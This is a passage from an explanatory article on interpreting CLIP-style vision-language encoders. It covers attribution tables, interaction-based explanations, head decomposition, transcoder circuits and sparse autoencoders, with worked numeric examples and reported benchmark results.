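f(x)·g(y) − f(r)·g(y) − f(x)·g(q) + f(r)·g(q)

This is the score of the real image with the real caption, minus the score of the black image with the real caption, minus the score of the real image with the empty caption, plus the score of the black image with the empty caption. The calculation works because the encoders are separate, so the change in one embedding doesn't depend on the other input. In practice, a program approximates each integral with an average over several steps. The straight path also determines how credit is shared. It gives stripes and hooves half each for the non-linear unit in the previous section, which fired only when both were present.

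Suppose an image has two patches, one showing a zebra and one showing grass, and the caption has the words "zebra" and "grass". Let the patch vectors be (0.8, 0.1) and (0, 0.5), and the word vectors (0.7, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). The table is then:

| | "zebra" | "grass" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra patch | 0.54 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Grass patch | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

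If the black image has the embedding f(r) = (0.1, 0) and the empty caption has g(q) = (0, 0.1), then the real image and caption have the embeddings f(x) = (0.9, 0.6) and g(y) = (0.5, 0.5). The real image and caption score 0.75 together. The black image scores 0.05 with the real caption, the real image scores 0.06 with the empty caption, and the black image scores 0 with the empty caption. The entries should therefore sum to 0.75 − 0.05 − 0.06 + 0 = 0.64, which matches their actual sum.

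A heat map of the image would show only the row totals, and a heat map of the caption only the column totals. Suppose the four entries were instead 0.14 and 0.30 in the top row and 0.30 and −0.10 in the bottom row. The totals, and therefore both heat maps, would stay the same, but the zebra patch would now match "grass" more strongly than "zebra".

### Tests on CLIP

Moeller and colleagues applied the method to three of OpenAI's CLIP models and to similar models trained on five other collections of images and text. They used 50 integration steps and started from the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder, because starting from the raw input takes much more computation. The photographs came from COCO, Flickr30k and a set called Hard Negative Captions, all of which mark where objects are with boxes.

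The deletion test removes patches from the image in order of their attribution, highest first, while keeping the caption fixed. If the ranking is good, the image-caption similarity score falls quickly, so the area under the curve of score against patches removed is small. The insertion test adds the patches in the same order, and a good ranking gives a large area. Both tests work the same way on the caption's tokens, with the image held fixed.

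The main competitor was InteractionLIME, which hides random patches and tokens, records the scores and fits a table of weights that predicts them. Moeller and colleagues had to rebuild it because its code was not available. These are the areas for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COCO:

| Test | Second-order attribution | InteractionLIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting patches (lower is better) | 16.33 | 20.25 | 20.47 |
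| Inserting patches (higher is better) | 24.43 | 20.58 | 20.47 |
| Deleting tokens (lower is better) | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Inserting tokens (higher is better) | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

InteractionLIME ranked patches hardly better than chance but ranked tokens about as well as second-order attribution. On a model trained on LAION and fine-tuned on COCO, it ranked tokens slightly better, with an area of 4.05 against 4.32 for deletion and 9.89 against 9.26 for insertion. Moeller and colleagues suspect that its 1,000 random samples are enough for a caption of about ten tokens but too few for an image of about 200 patches.

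Another test checked whether the image patch with the highest attribution for a word such as "clock" lay inside the clock's bounding box. For OpenAI's model on COCO, it did in 79.0% of cases, compared with 34.9% for InteractionLIME and 54.6% for Interaction-CAM, which amounts to second-order attribution with one integration step and zeros as references.

A miss in this test could come from an error in the explanation or in the model. Moeller and colleagues use high scores as evidence for their method and low ones as evidence about CLIP, which is somewhat circular. Fine-tuning helps to separate the two causes because it changes only the model. After five rounds of ordinary contrastive training on COCO, the LAION model's hit rate rose from 63.3% to 83.2%, so the model probably caused many of the earlier misses.

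Before fine-tuning, that model's results varied widely between objects. On average, 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" fell inside the box around the sheep, compared with only 7% for "snowboard" and its box. The shares for mobile phones and baseball bats were also low. Object size presumably explains part of this variation, since even a random map puts more of its weight on an elephant than on a phone. But most objects improved with fine-tuning, which size can't explain.

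Moeller and colleagues then sorted about 200 of the worst cases from each of three models by cause. Roughly half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields, as we would expect if captions rarely require the model to distinguish those objects. The other causes were partly hidden objects, unusual scenes, plain misidentifications and attributions that extended slightly beyond a box.

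The tables also contain negative entries, without which a mismatch between image and text couldn't lower the score. In photographs with two different objects, the entries linking a word to the object it names were positive overall in 97.1% of cases, while those linking it to the other object were negative in 65.6%.

### Hiding parts of the input

Second-order attribution needs access to the network's gradients. Another family of methods needs only the model's scores. These methods build on Shapley and Banzhaf values, which game theorists use to divide a team's result among its players. Here the players are image patches and caption tokens, and the result is the score when only some of them are visible.

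Suppose everything else is hidden, and the score is 0.10 with neither the zebra patch nor the word "zebra" visible, 0.12 with only the patch, 0.15 with only the word, and 0.45 with both. Their interaction is

0.45 − 0.12 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.28

This combines four scores in the same way as the total of the second-order attribution table, but for a single pair instead of the whole image and caption. The result may depend on which other parts are visible, so a Banzhaf interaction averages it over every possible choice of visible parts. A Shapley interaction instead weights the choices so that each number of visible parts has the same total weight.

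With 49 patches and 20 tokens, there are more than 10²⁰ choices for the other 67 parts. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, therefore sample some of them and fit a formula to the resulting scores. Their method, FIxLIP, predicts the score for a set M of visible parts as

e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the parts in M and the second over all pairs in M, including pairs of patches and pairs of tokens. Separate encoders reduce the computation needed for sampling, because a computer can encode 1,000 partly hidden images and 1,000 partly hidden captions, then combine them into a million scores. In the tests, this made the model's computation more than twenty times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster.

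To see whether explanations could tell objects apart, Baniecki and colleagues joined four ImageNet photographs into one picture and wrote captions naming between one and four of the objects. They measured how much of the total interaction strength had the right sign, positive between a label and its own photograph and negative between a label and the others. A random explanation scores 0.25. The results for CLIP ViT-B/32 were as follows:

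| Method | 1 label | 2 labels | 3 labels | 4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values without interactions | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, with about 70% of parts visible | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Heat maps had little chance of passing with several labels, because each patch has the same value for every label. It is more informative to compare second-order attribution with FIxLIP, since both produce pairs. Second-order attribution did better with two or more labels, but FIxLIP did much better at deletion and insertion. Baniecki and colleagues think second-order attribution did worse on those two tests because it covers only pairs of a patch and a token, and leaves out the effects of single patches and tokens and of pairs within the image or caption. However, FIxLIP also has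 an advantage in the deletion test, because it learns from partly hidden inputs and the test also uses partly hidden inputs.

The main drawback of FIxLIP is the amount of computation it needs. For the comparisons above, it used about two million scores per image-caption pair, while a heat map takes about a second. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which fits decision trees to a smaller sample of scores and calculates the interactions exactly from the trees. On 200 COCO pairs, with between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls each, ProxySHAP gave better deletion and insertion results than FIxLIP's original fitting procedure. An optional correction for the trees' errors made it about ten times slower and didn't improve the results.

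### The choice of reference

Using a black image to represent the absence of input affects the attributions. Applying second-order attribution directly to pixels would give no credit to black pixels, such as those in a zebra's stripes, because xᵢ − rᵢ = 0 for each of them. Starting from a hidden layer avoids this because a dark region in a photograph usually has a different representation there from the same region in a black image. But Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that by that layer, each patch's representation has mixed with information from other patches.

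The reference also matters when a classifier chooses between labels. Moeller and colleagues treat all the scores that involve a reference as roughly zero, but contrastive training doesn't require this. Let y be "a photo of a zebra" and z be "a photo of a tiger". Subtracting the sum of the tiger's table from that of the zebra's gives

f(x)·[g(y) − g(z)] − f(r)·[g(y) − g(z)]

The first term is the lead of "zebra" over "tiger" on the photograph, and the second is the same lead on a black image. If the black image scores 0.20 with "zebra" and 0.15 with "tiger", then 0.05 of the lead on the photograph is missing from the tables. That 0.05 comes from a bias toward "zebra" that has nothing to do with the photograph.

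FIxLIP hides image patches by setting them to zero after the usual colour normalisation, which makes them a flat, average colour, and it switches off hidden caption tokens. When FIxLIP and second-order attribution disagree, the choice of filler may explain some of the difference.

### Inputs unlike any photograph

Blanking out most of an image, like setting part of an embedding to zero, creates an input that hardly ever occurs in practice. Baniecki and colleagues let the user choose how much to hide. Explanations fitted with 70% of parts visible were more accurate for the first half of the deletions, and those fitted with 30% visible for the second half. Which patch is most important therefore depends partly on how much of the image is hidden.

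Captions have a similar problem. In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) studied BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. Its text encoder can split "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", so hiding "dle" leaves "sad", which has nothing to do with clots. They used a grammar parser to group the pieces into phrases and then hid whole phrases. On captions of fewer than ten words, the area between the insertion and deletion curves rose from 0.73 to 0.79, though results varied widely between captions, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41.

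On captions of more than 30 words, the separate pieces did slightly better than the grouped ones. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the separate pieces capture the model's scattered response to adverbs and background detail, which grouping smooths over. If the score depends on those details, the grouped explanation, though easier to read, is less faithful.

A method can also score well on the insertion test because it optimises nearly the same thing that the test measures. *PhaseWin* (2026) searches for the order of image regions that restores a score fastest. This is useful for studying mistakes, because the search can target either the wrong label that CLIP chose or the right one that it missed. But since the search is so close to the test, a high insertion score is weak evidence that the order reflects how CLIP processes the intact image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examined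 this problem in two image classifiers without text encoders. Maps optimised only for insertion depended less on the pathways that the classifier used for the original image. Adding a constraint restored that dependence but lost part of the gain in insertion score.

Changing a word in the caption avoids blank inputs. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in each of 100 COCO captions with a plausible but wrong one, so both versions were ordinary sentences. The image-text score fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the attribution between the changed word and the original object. On automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1% of cases, but the attribution fell in only 74.1%.

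### Where the match is and what it is

Ask for a heat map of "cat" on a photograph of a dog, and the dog may light up. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace this to overlapping text embeddings. Let a and b be the embeddings of "dog" and "cat", each of length 1, with cosine similarity c. Then b equals c times a plus a remainder perpendicular to a. If the heat map depends linearly on the text embedding, as they show is at least approximately true of several common methods, then

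map("cat") = c × map("dog") + map(remainder)

Across all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet's class names, the average similarity was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10. With c = 0.59, a patch with a value of 0.8 on the dog map gets 0.47 on the cat map from the overlap alone, which the remainder can then raise or lower. Bilgiç and colleagues subtract from the query everything it shares with a list of competing words, then draw the map from what is left.

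A map that highlights a dog for the label "cat" may well be faithful, although this effect has been called a hallucination. If fur and four legs raise the score for "cat", then the dog's patches did contribute to that score. But the map does not show that the model found a cat. For a choice between two labels, it makes more sense to map the difference between their scores, because anything that raises both equally cancels out.

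Tables of patches and words have the same limitation. In one photograph that Baniecki and colleagues examined, the strongest interaction linked the token "doll" to a patch containing the printed word "dollar". The reason is easy to guess because the patch contains little besides the lettering. A patch from the side of a zebra contains stripes, short hair and part of the animal's outline, and hiding it removes all of them at once. A strong entry for that patch and "zebra" therefore wouldn't show which of them CLIP had used. Finding out would require changing one property and keeping the others, for example by editing the image to make the zebra plain brown.

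## Which components of the image encoder carry which properties?

The methods in the previous section divide a score among image patches and words. A zebra's stripes and outline lie in the same patches, but different parts of the image encoder may process them, so dividing the score among those parts could separate their effects. The first step, dividing the score, is simple in a vision transformer, the type of network in CLIP's ViT versions, because the output is a sum of contributions from its parts.

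### The embedding as a sum

A vision transformer turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds one extra vector, the class token. The tokens then go through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between tokens. The MLP block, which consists of two linear steps with a non-linear one between them, processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the tokens it receives. After the last layer, a matrix P converts the class token into the image embedding.

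Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote the embedding as

f(x) = P z₀ + Σₗ P Aₗ + Σₗ P Mₗ

Here z₀ is the class token at the start, and Aₗ and Mₗ are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer l add to it. The attention part splits further. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds a weighted sum over the tokens:

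Aₗ = Σₕ Σᵢ αₗₕᵢ Wₗₕ zᵢ

The vector zᵢ is token i as it enters the block, αₗₕᵢ is the attention weight that head h assigns to it, and Wₗₕ is a fixed matrix for that head. Multiplying one of these terms by P gives the contribution of one patch through one head in one layer. ViT-L-14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, so there are 98,688 such terms.

Every term has as many entries as a text embedding, so its dot product with a text embedding is its share of the image-text score. Take the photograph from the first section, with the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that two heads and a remainder produced it:

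| | Contribution | Share of "zebra" score | Share of "tiger" score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.46 | 0.51 | −0.05 |
| Head B | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Everything else | (0, 0.3) | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Total | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Head A contributes most to the zebra score, but it contributes even more to the tiger score. Head B does more to explain why "zebra" won. Rotating the axes of the embedding space would not change any head's contribution, because each contribution is a dot product.

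The network rescales the class token just before applying P, and CLIP then scales the embedding to length 1. Both scale factors depend on the whole vector, so the shares add up only if we measure the factors for each image and treat them as constants.

### Direct effects by layer

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, the kind that substitutes averages instead of zeros, on three open versions of CLIP. Averaging out the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks at once lowered ImageNet accuracy only slightly:

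| Model | Original accuracy | MLP contributions averaged out | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

Averaging out the attention layers, starting from the first, hardly changed accuracy until the last four layers, where accuracy fell drastically.

The ablation changes only what a block adds directly to the final sum. Later layers still receive the block's original output, so the early layers and the MLP blocks may matter indirectly. For example, a stripe detector in layer 5 could be essential but have no direct effect if a head in layer 22 passes its result on.

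### Text labels for heads

The algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues use to describe a head is called TextSpan. It needs the head's contributions to the embeddings of many images and a pool of candidate sentences, in this case 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. It then works as follows:

1. Take the dot product of every sentence's embedding with the head's contribution to every image.
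2. Choose the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove that sentence's direction from all the contributions and from the remaining sentences.
4. Repeat until there are m sentences.

The algorithm looks for variation because a head that adds the same vector to every image does nothing to distinguish them. The quantity it tries to maximise is the variance that the chosen set of sentences T explains,

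V(T) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖Proj_T(cₖ − c̄)‖²

where cₖ is the head's contribution to image k, c̄ is the average contribution, and Proj_T keeps only the part that lies in the space spanned by the sentences' embeddings. There is no formula for the best set, so TextSpan picks one sentence at a time.

Suppose a head contributes (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) to four images, and the candidates are "an oval" at (1, 0), "a circle" at (0.8, 0.6) and "a red object" at (0, 1). The variances of the contributions along these directions are 2.0, 1.46 and 0.5, so "an oval" comes first. Step 3 then removes its direction to keep near-synonyms from filling the list. This reduces "a circle" to (0, 0.6), with a variance of 0.18, while "a red object" keeps its 0.5 and comes second.

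Applied to the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L, the method produced lists such as these:

| Head | Researchers' label | Among the top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | A semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle; an oval |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geo-locations | Photos from the Arizona desert, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro |
| Layer 22, head 2 | Locations | Urban park greenery; a cosy home interior; a subway station |
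| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | Photos with the letters V, F and D |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | Six subjects; four people; an image of the number 3 |

Even these lists are ambiguous. The "counting" list mixes groups of people with written numbers, so the head may respond to numerals as well as to quantities. Many other heads have no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may not represent a coherent property, that the pool may lack sentences describing what a head represents, or that some heads may have a clear role only in combination with others.

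One test replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 sentences and averaged out everything else. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. This small drop is weak evidence that the sentences capture what the heads do, because a single head in ViT-L can only produce vectors in a 64-dimensional subspace, which 60 directions nearly fill. Better evidence is that ChatGPT's sentences preserved more accuracy than common words or random directions at every list size, starting from 10.

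The labels also depend on the algorithm. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares TextSpan's five best descriptions for each head with those from another sparse method. For head 8 of layer 22, the two lists were almost five standard deviations more similar than average. For head 8 of layer 20, they shared a general theme but differed substantially. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) introduces a score for how well a head's descriptions fit a single concept label, and reports that CLIP's most informative heads improve performance but also amplify bias.

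### Heat maps from the same sum

Adding the terms over layers and heads gives one vector per patch, and the dot products of these vectors with a phrase's embedding form a heat map. Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map for all ImageNet class names and counted every patch above a threshold as part of the object. On 4,276 images with marked outlines, this method correctly classified 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for Grad-CAM, the best earlier method on this measure.

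As with the bounding-box test in the previous section, a faithful map can score badly here if the model itself relied on the background.

A map for one head and one phrase is more specific, because it shows both where the evidence was in the image and which component used it. In a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the patches showing the tower contributed most to the direction "Photo taken in Paris, France" in one geolocation head.

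### Removing the heads behind a spurious cue

If a head is correctly labeled with a property, removing the head should remove the model's use of that property. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. Models tend to misclassify a water bird in front of a forest. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies worst.

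The researchers read TextSpan's descriptions, manually picked the heads for geolocation and image location, and replaced their direct contributions with averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

| Model | Original | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed | Lead over random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 5.2 |
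| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 15.2 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 6.3 |

The 25-point gain for ViT-L is the best-known result, but removing ten random heads could produce ten of those points. The other 15 are better evidence for the labels. An improvement after removing a head is not enough to confirm what the head did, because removal can help for other reasons. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025), removing one head from a 144-head CLIP model improved average recall in an image-text search by up to 1.2%.

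### Encoders without a text encoder

Comparing a head with text is possible in CLIP because its two encoders share a space. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the approach to encoders trained without captions. Their program works backwards through the calculation of the embedding and splits every linear step into a sum, stopping at non-linear steps. It then learns a linear map fᵢ from each component's contribution cᵢ into CLIP's space, by minimising

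average[1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), CLIP embedding)] + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

The first part makes the translated contributions add up to a vector that points in the same direction as CLIP's embedding of the image. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. Otherwise, a map could stretch the texture direction and shrink the shape direction, making a shape component look like a texture component.

The translation is rough. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it on an encoder trained on ImageNet's labels, where they could also describe each component using the encoder's own classifier. Only 18.5% of the top-ten class names in the two descriptions matched exactly, compared with 8% when they used a single map for all components.

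They also found that components often carried several properties each and often shared a property with other components. So they scored every pair of component and property instead of giving each component a label. For "pattern", they embedded phrases such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern", and measured how closely each component's contribution followed the whole image embedding within the space those phrases span. Components that scored high for pattern but low for other properties matched a leopard-print handbag with photographs of leopards, while the fabric components matched it with other glossy bags.

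Averaging out ten components that scored high for location but not for birds raised worst-group accuracy on a cleaned-up version of Waterbirds in all six encoders tested. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4% for CLIP and from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO, but only from 96.7% to 97.8% for DINOv2, which had little room to improve.

The effect of losing layers depends on the encoder. Averaging out just the last few layers reduced CLIP and DINOv2 to zero accuracy on ImageNet. Encoders trained on ImageNet reached zero only after losing more than half their layers, presumably because several layers carried the same information.

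### Neurons acting through later heads

The direct sum leaves out everything that one component does by changing the input of another. In their study of neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues added one more step, the path from a neuron through the later attention heads to the embedding. The neuron's second-order effect is the sum of this product over all later heads and all tokens:

(pᵢ αₗₕᵢ) × (P Wₗₕ w)

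Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation on token i, and w is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the token, scaled by that activation. If the neuron's activation on a patch is 2 and a later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.3, the neuron adds 0.6 times a fixed vector to the embedding, and only the 0.6 depends on the image.

The neurons with large second-order effects were in layers 8–10 of a 12-layer CLIP, just before the attention layers with large direct effects. Each neuron mattered for less than 2% of images. Its effect pointed in roughly the same direction each time, so replacing that effect with a single direction of varying strength hardly changed accuracy. The researchers could therefore describe a neuron with text embeddings, and they found neurons that respond to both ships and cars this way.

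In five two-way choices, 5% to 23% of the pictures generated to exploit such overlaps fooled CLIP, compared with about 1% or less when the neurons were chosen at random. The shared neurons are a weakness, though most of the pictures failed to exploit it. The neurons also gave slightly better object outlines than the direct sum, with 78.1% of pixels correct compared with 76.5%.

The calculation holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect a neuron has on where later heads attend. It also misses cases where neurons switch other neurons on or off, which is how a network would combine stripes and hooves into "zebra".

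### Transcoders

Following influence from one MLP block to the next is difficult because each block is non-linear and its neurons respond to several things at once. A transcoder is a substitute for the block. It has many more units, called features, but only a few are active at a time:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_decᵀ z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the output match that of the original MLP block for the same input x, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the token when active.

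Because the layers add their outputs together, the influence of an earlier feature on a later one is a product:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Suppose a stripe feature has an activation of 2 and the decoder vector (0.5, 0.2), and a later animal feature has the encoder vector (0.6, 1.0). The dot product of the two vectors is 0.5, so the stripe feature adds 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the animal feature's input. Only the activation changes from image to image, because the dot product is computed from the weights.

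A transcoder is only useful if it behaves like the block it replaces. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested a version that reconstructs each MLP output from features in that layer and all earlier ones. They put it into CLIP ViT-B/32 and measured zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the original model scored 61.65%:

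| MLP blocks replaced | On the class token only | On all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 61.39% | 61.20% |
| Last 5 | 61.86% | 62.08% |
| All 12 | 61.74% | 51.12% |

The small direct effect of the MLP blocks on the class token helps explain the good results for that token. The patches are a harder test, and their errors build up from layer to layer. ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, lost less, falling from 65.97% to 58.82%.

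Chatzoudis and colleagues also scored each earlier layer by how much it contributed to reconstructing the last MLP output. On 100 ImageNet classes, removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers' contributions preserved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the scores separated important layers from unimportant ones less clearly, since keeping only the top four gave 60.0% accuracy, about the same as removing the top one (59.7%).

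### Circuits for abstract concepts

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes one in CLIP for a mobile phone. Its features represent a uniform blue colour in layer 3, a keypad in layer 6, a device with buttons in layer 7 and a communication device in layers 9 and 10. A sequence this plausible is easy to accept without enough evidence, which is a reason to test such circuits by intervening on them.

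In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (October 2026), Ding, Ma and colleagues proposed that encoders recognise abstract concepts, such as anger, through concrete stand-ins, such as fire. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and trained a transcoder with 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers of an open CLIP ViT-B/32. Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoders lowered the model's accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but changed its first choice for about one image in ten.

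For each image, the program starts at the score for the right concept and works backwards, keeping only connections that raise the score. It gives the score a credit of 1, divides this among the features that feed into it in proportion to their influence, and repeats the division for each feature. Across 3,000 icons, the average circuit had 162 features. Most of the credit went to features in the early and middle layers, which mainly represented colours and simple shapes. Objects made up a larger share in deeper layers. For icons with the word written on them, the circuits took a different route, from simple shapes to text. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which is trained without captions.

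The feature labels came from correlating activations with lists of visible things that a language model had compiled. For each image, the program deleted labels for anything absent from that image. This makes sense for a feature that responds to both "red" and "circle", but it also guarantees that every remaining label will look plausible. A human check helps address this problem. Three people judged 300 links between a feature's label and the abstract concept. Among the links where a majority agreed, 74.6% were judged to have a specific relation to the concept, compared with 22.9% for mismatched pairs.

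To test whether the circuits mattered, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the features with the most credit. At the highest noise level, the probability of the right concept fell by a factor of 4 to 30, depending on how much of the circuit they disturbed. Adding the same noise to an equal number of features outside the circuit changed that probability by less than 1%.

The reverse test kept the circuit and disrupted everything else. The circuit alone did no better than a random set of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features brought back 50% of the original score, and restoring 4% brought back 98%. With a random set in place of the circuit, the score stayed near 23%, so the circuit seems necessary. But the transcoders have 589,824 features, of which only about 5% are active for a given image. If the 4% is a share of all the features outside the circuit, it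 amounts to about 23,600 features, or most of the active ones, and a list of 162 features would be far from a complete explanation.

### Why a circuit holds for one image

The influence between two features is a simple product only because the calculation holds parts of the network fixed. Ding and colleagues fix which features survive the TopK step and treat each layer's normalisation as multiplication by a constant. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the more general form, with a matrix J between the two vectors to account for the layers in between. The calculation of J also holds the attention weights at their values for the given input.

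All of these change from one photograph to another. Suppose the stripe feature reaches the animal feature through an attention head. If the head gives the striped patch a weight of 0.3 in one photograph and 0.05 in another, the same amount of stripe has six times as much influence in the first. In a third photograph, the animal feature may not be among the k largest, in which case its connection to the stripe feature has no effect.

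Even for the original photograph, the circuit describes the network only with its current activations and attention weights. Erasing the stripes may shift the attention weights and activate other features, so subtracting the stripes' influence may not predict the new score. Noise tests rerun the network and include such changes, so they are better evidence than the influence values alone.

Using only the weights, which are the same for every input, may not fully avoid the problem. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that, in language models, strong weight-based connections between features often reflected real ones but didn't always hold across contexts. They also point to earlier work that averaged influences over a dataset. The averages often differed greatly from the raw weights, and they depend on the dataset. Circuit tracing in generative models is also specific to the input. *Circuit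 Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes each graph for one fixed prompt.

### Circuits for whole classes

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for connections between heads and MLP blocks that matter across many images of a class. They take 128 photographs of the class and make a copy of each, using software to replace the object with plausible background. They then test the connections one at a time by replacing the signal from the original with the signal from the copy. If the class score hardly changes, they drop the connection.

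In an ImageNet classifier, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the class. The circuits were about ten times smaller than equally accurate ones from the best competing method. But different samples of photographs gave different circuits for the same class, and these circuits shared only 60–80% of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the model. When two connections do the same job, the procedure can drop whichever it tests first and must then keep the other.

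The method also finds circuits that cause errors. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture changes the label CLIP gives it. Żukowska and colleagues located the connections that carry the written word and subtracted its typical signal from them. For large lettering, the attacks' success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

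Studies of individual attention heads agree that CLIP has identifiable components for written text. *Dyslexify* (2025) found that information about the written word emerges abruptly in the second half of the layers, and traced it to attention heads that add it to the class token. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites another study that found letter-reading heads in late layers. Żukowska and colleagues could also stop typographic attacks by intervening in early layers. This is compatible with the late-layer findings if the image patches carry the word early on and the class token receives it later.

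For ordinary classes, the comparison image is a copy that keeps the original's background. Connections that carry only background information therefore have nearly the same signal in both images, and the procedure drops them. Żukowska and colleagues intended this because they wanted circuits for objects. But if CLIP recognised zebras partly by the dry grass, their circuit for "zebra" would not show it.

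## Can readable features be learned without naming them first?

The transcoders in the previous section learn their features from data, and people name the features afterwards. A sparse autoencoder does the same for a single vector, such as CLIP's image embedding. It rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Because nobody chooses the concepts in advance, the dictionary can contain some that no one thought to look for. It can also contain directions that match no concept, or leave out concepts that people care about.

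### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder has two steps:

z = σ(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_decᵀ z + b

The encoder turns the embedding x into z, a list with one activation per feature. The vector b is typically close to an average embedding, and σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, a row of W_dec, and sums the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. For CLIP embeddings with 768 numbers, a dictionary might hold 6,144 directions.

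The simplest loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, and λ sets its weight. The directions need a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, the program could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

Suppose a zebra photograph has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), b is zero, and the dictionary has three directions: stripes (1, 0), hooves (0, 1) and zebra (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 0.6 for stripes and 0.8 for hooves reconstruct the embedding perfectly, and so does an activation of 1 for zebra alone. With λ = 0.1, the first solution has a loss of 0.14 and the second a loss of 0.10, so training favours the single zebra feature.

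### Keeping most activations at zero

The L1 penalty also suppresses activations. In the example, the best activation for zebra is 0.95 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, identify this suppression as one of two weaknesses in the usual methods. The other is the rigid limit in TopK, where k is the same for every image, regardless of how much the image shows.

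BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch during training, so an image of a crowded scene can activate more features than one of a clear sky. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, while the loss penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

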